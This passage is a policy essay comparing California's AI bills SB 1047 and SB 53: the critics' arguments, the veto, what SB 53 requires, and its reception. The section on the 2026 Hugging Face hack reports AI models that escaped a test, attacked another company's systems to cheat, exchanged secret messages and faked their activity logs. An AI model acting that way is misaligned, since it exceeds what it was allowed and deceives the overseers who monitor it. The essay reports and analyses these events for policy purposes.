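This came close to what Mowshowitz had said about existing law. Ball also now described SB 1047 as "a tort liability bill (though not strict liability)". As one compromise, he proposed a negligence rule that would protect companies from lawsuits if they followed industry best practice. This differed from the August version of SB 1047 mainly in making compliance decisive rather than one consideration. He preferred to have AI systems negotiate contracts for each customer, with developers protected from tort claims in exchange.

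Ball accepted that contracts would not deal with catastrophes, but he doubted that liability could either, because managers tend to ignore extreme and unlikely losses. If he is right, this weakens the case for Weil's proposal and for the damages in SB 1047. It matters less for the bill's testing, publication and audit rules, which would have applied whether or not managers worried about lawsuits.

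### The Frontier Model Division and the board

Ball's longest-running objection was to the regulator. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), he imagined working at the Frontier Model Division if catastrophic risks never appeared. Its staff would have little to do except file paperwork and would want to prove their worth. If parents started using AI to teach their children at home, the public schools would lose pupils, and the teachers' unions and their allies in the Legislature would ask the Division to look into the models involved. The Division would reread the safety certificates, find that a developer could not really give the assurance the law required, and encourage a lawsuit. Legislators might reward it with more staff and wider powers.

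Each step in Ball's scenario is believable, and agencies do look for more work. But the Division could not approve or reject models, and only the Attorney General could sue. The expansion Ball feared would have required either a new law or a lawsuit that was nominally about catastrophic risk but really meant to protect schools, and a judge would have had to accept the stated grounds. His concern about fine-tuned models was better founded, because the June text let the Division lower their computing threshold without limit. The August amendments fixed this with the $10 million minimum.

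The board that replaced the Division would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, with Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each. The board's work would have covered audit rules, computing thresholds and guidance on preventing critical harm.

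Ball wrote that the Division still existed "in all but name", because the board kept most of its important functions and the board's guidance would become rules in practice. Mowshowitz thought the objection had been met, because nobody had to follow the guidance and most of the reports would go to the Attorney General. He also saw a drawback, which was that the state would no longer have an office that built expertise on frontier models.

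Ball was right about the guidance. Developers had to "consider" it, and Mowshowitz himself said it would count towards what was reasonable. A company that ignored the board's advice and then had an accident would have had to justify that decision in court. But Ball's story about the schools depended on a permanent staff looking for work to do, and it applies less well to nine appointees in an existing agency. The amendments did little about political pressure, the other half of his argument. The power to sue stayed with California's Attorney General, who is elected and so has reasons to listen to teachers' unions or technology companies.

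## Why did SB 53 meet less opposition, and how has it worked?

The August 2024 amendments addressed many complaints about SB 1047's wording, but critics still had broader objections that it was too early to legislate and that a state was the wrong government to do it.

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball argued that the bill's supporters had a high burden of proof because the bill would weaken two things he credited for the success of software: the freedom to release products without permission, and broad waivers of liability. He counted the warnings of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton as evidence, but not nearly enough, and promised to update his views if new evidence of danger appeared. Mowshowitz thought nobody could time regulation well when a technology improves exponentially. A legislature will act either too early or too late, he argued, so waiting for proof means acting too late.

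Ball also thought AI safety law belonged to the federal government. The bill's board needed experts in weapons of mass destruction, which he took as a sign that California was doing the federal government's job. Developers would have had to give the state's Attorney General unredacted safety plans, and Ball feared these might include classified results from tests done with federal agencies. He and Rozenshtein had argued in *Lawfare* that Congress should preempt state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He expected California to be able to control the biggest companies for now, but probably not once models became really dangerous, and he worried that Congress might then never pass its own law. He supported the bill anyway because he did not expect Congress to act.

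### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted, but rejected both of these arguments. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted with comments in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's design, especially its focus on the largest models, and wanted a law based on evidence of how AI was developing.

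Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation. A few weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry, and now he was complaining that it left small models alone. Mowshowitz suspected the real reasons were lobbying, fear for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Ball was the only person he found who took even part of the explanation as sincere.

Mowshowitz and Ball both disliked the alternative Newsom seemed to prefer, regulating particular uses of AI. Mowshowitz argued that this would not prevent catastrophes, because people can turn a capable general model to almost any use, and nobody can enforce rules on its use once the weights are public. He also expected a growing list of requirements for the small companies and academics that SB 1047 did not cover. Ball was even more worried, and pointed out that California already required companies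 bidding for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

Mowshowitz also looked at share prices for signs that investors had feared the bill. Technology shares barely moved on 17 September, when the chance of it becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket, or after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to reduce spending on Nvidia's chips. It is weak evidence about developers of open models, who were Ball's main concern, because they account for a small part of Nvidia's sales.

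Mowshowitz repeated his warning that the industry would probably never get a lighter bill than SB 1047, and wrongly expected the next one to be worse. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which was lighter but still regulated the developers of large models.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to recommend a policy. Li had opposed SB 1047. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, the group's report mostly repeated the policies Newsom had vetoed but barely discussed liability. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report.

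The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duties. The lighter ones apply to any company that itself uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, including later fine-tuning, so the law does not cover a startup that makes small changes to someone else's open model. The heavier duties apply if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

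| | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Must publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Not required | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
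| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Misleading statements | Forbidden about catastrophic risk | Also forbidden about compliance with the framework |
| Maximum fine | None in the penalty section | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

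The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a standard for any of them. Companies have a reason to be vague, because the Attorney General can enforce a specific promise, such as an outside test of every model for knowledge of biological weapons, more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing. However, Transformer pointed out that courts could use the published plans to decide what reasonable care means in the industry, so the law may affect liability without mentioning it.

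SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives the maximum as $10 million for repeated violations. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the late amendments.

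A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine. Under SB 1047's final text, the first fine for even the cheapest newly trained covered model could have reached $10 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine for a missing report or a broken promise even if nobody was hurt.

### Why the fight was smaller

SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, liability for critical harm, and rules for computing clusters. It has no equivalent of the Board of Frontier Models. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, but only the Legislature can make them.

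Wiener narrowed SB 53 again in September 2025. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments removed the independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told CalMatters in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final changes. The office's involvement probably explains much of why SB 53 became law, since SB 1047 had also passed the Legislature easily before the governor vetoed it.

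OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53, according to Tran's (2025) *Lawfare* analysis, *Governing Frontier AI*, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. But companies now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, and Transformer was told that they mostly did so in Wiener's office rather than in public. Tran counted the investor Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and Ball among the former critics of SB 1047 who praised SB 53.

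Ball told Transformer he was about 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September, and Newsom did. Ball doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but thought the bill could still be worthwhile. He also told TechCrunch that it was a "victory for reasonable voices" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*).

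He hardly had to change his mind to say this. SB 53 has nothing like the Frontier Model Division, lets companies write their own standards and creates no liability for harm, so it avoided his three main objections to SB 1047. It also puts its heaviest duties on large companies, an approach Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for earlier in 2025. He did change his position on one point, as he was now willing to accept a state law on a subject he had said belonged to the federal government. He didn't have to accept that AI had become more dangerous, because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047.

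Mowshowitz could also support SB 53 without giving up his earlier view, because the bill kept most of the disclosure he had valued in SB 1047. It did not keep the audits that would have checked what companies disclosed.

### Criticism that the law was too weak

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell, a reporter for the San Francisco Public Press, wrote that lobbying had weakened SB 53. His *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) argued that late amendments had left too few people with whistleblower protection. The law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably excludes engineers who train models but have no safety role, and certainly excludes contractors.

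The gap is smaller than it looks for employees, because California already forbids companies to punish any employee for reporting to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the engineer could report a broken safety promise and still be protected. The narrow definition matters most when an employee sees a serious danger but no violation. It also limits how many staff could use the new rules to contest ordinary layoffs.

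*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on an online forum, led to an argument about the law's ban on misleading statements. One reader thought the ban would encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Another replied that companies had to publish their risk assessments anyway, and that the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Both have a point, because a large developer must cover the subject in its official reports but can avoid it in interviews and blog posts.

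Groups outside California disagreed about whether the law was a good model for the country. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised its narrow scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency was not enough, because companies were already reporting that their models might help people make biological weapons.

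### The Hugging Face hack

The law's first major test came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. KQED reported that OpenAI said a few days later that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had escaped from an internal test and were looking for information to help them cheat on it. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that they had also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

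California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, as Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
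- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three do not fit. The fourth is less clear because it does not require injury. Faking activity logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but these models were apparently cheating on a test of something else. The state's position therefore seems to depend on the view that the hack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That view is defensible, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that models that broke out of a test and attacked another company did show such a risk.

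Until Wiener's late amendments in September 2025, losing control of a model could count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The change probably meant the hack did not have to be reported.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it. SB 1047's final text counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could still have disputed the level of risk. A fine would have been less certain, because the state would have had to show that OpenAI had broken one of the bill's duties and that this had caused the damage.

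SB 53 may still apply through OpenAI's own framework, which has to describe how the company manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow that framework, the Attorney General could seek a fine whether or not the hack was reportable. State lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were complying with the law.

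In 2024, Mowshowitz had noticed a similar weakness in another California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish information about their training data when they release a model, and he objected that most of the damage could already have happened by then. SB 53's transparency reports are also due at release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a report on it.

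### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Its proposed definition of the behaviour to monitor would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that only deceived its own developer.

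Some people suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for requesting more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted an executive who thought the cost of such safeguards could hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards were expensive and had delayed its research. But if the new duties applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold, they would fall on companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta rather than on startups. The suspicion would be much stronger if OpenAI asked to lower the threshold.

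Ball now has a stake in this debate too. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). He praised SB 53 before that, when OpenAI was still lobbying against the bill.

### State and federal rules

Tran thought SB 53 offered a way around the dispute over who should regulate AI. California can accept a federal law or guidance document in place of its own requirements, even if Congress has not overridden state law, and she called this "cooperative AI federalism". The clause is narrower than her description suggests, because it applies only to incident reporting. A company that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked Newsom for a much broader provision, under which California would treat a company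 as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it from their 2025 budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order discouraging state rules. Wiener responded in February 2026 by offering SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

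The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, found that the law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This supports Wiener's claim that a state can set an example, but it also gives the industry more reason to worry about conflicting rules, since each state can amend its own version.

The Carnegie report defended the law as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. This answers both sides of the argument about timing, because mandatory reports can supply the facts that Ball wanted policy to follow, and a disclosure law can start early at fairly low cost, which addresses Mowshowitz's fear of waiting too long. But the law only works if the state learns about important events, and the report said California still needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. It also said the state needed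 to build up its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that could automate AI research. The report had close ties to the law. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, was one of the report's writers, and Ball was an adviser.

The public cannot yet check how well the reporting works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due by the same date, as are the Department of Technology's first recommendations on which companies the law should cover.
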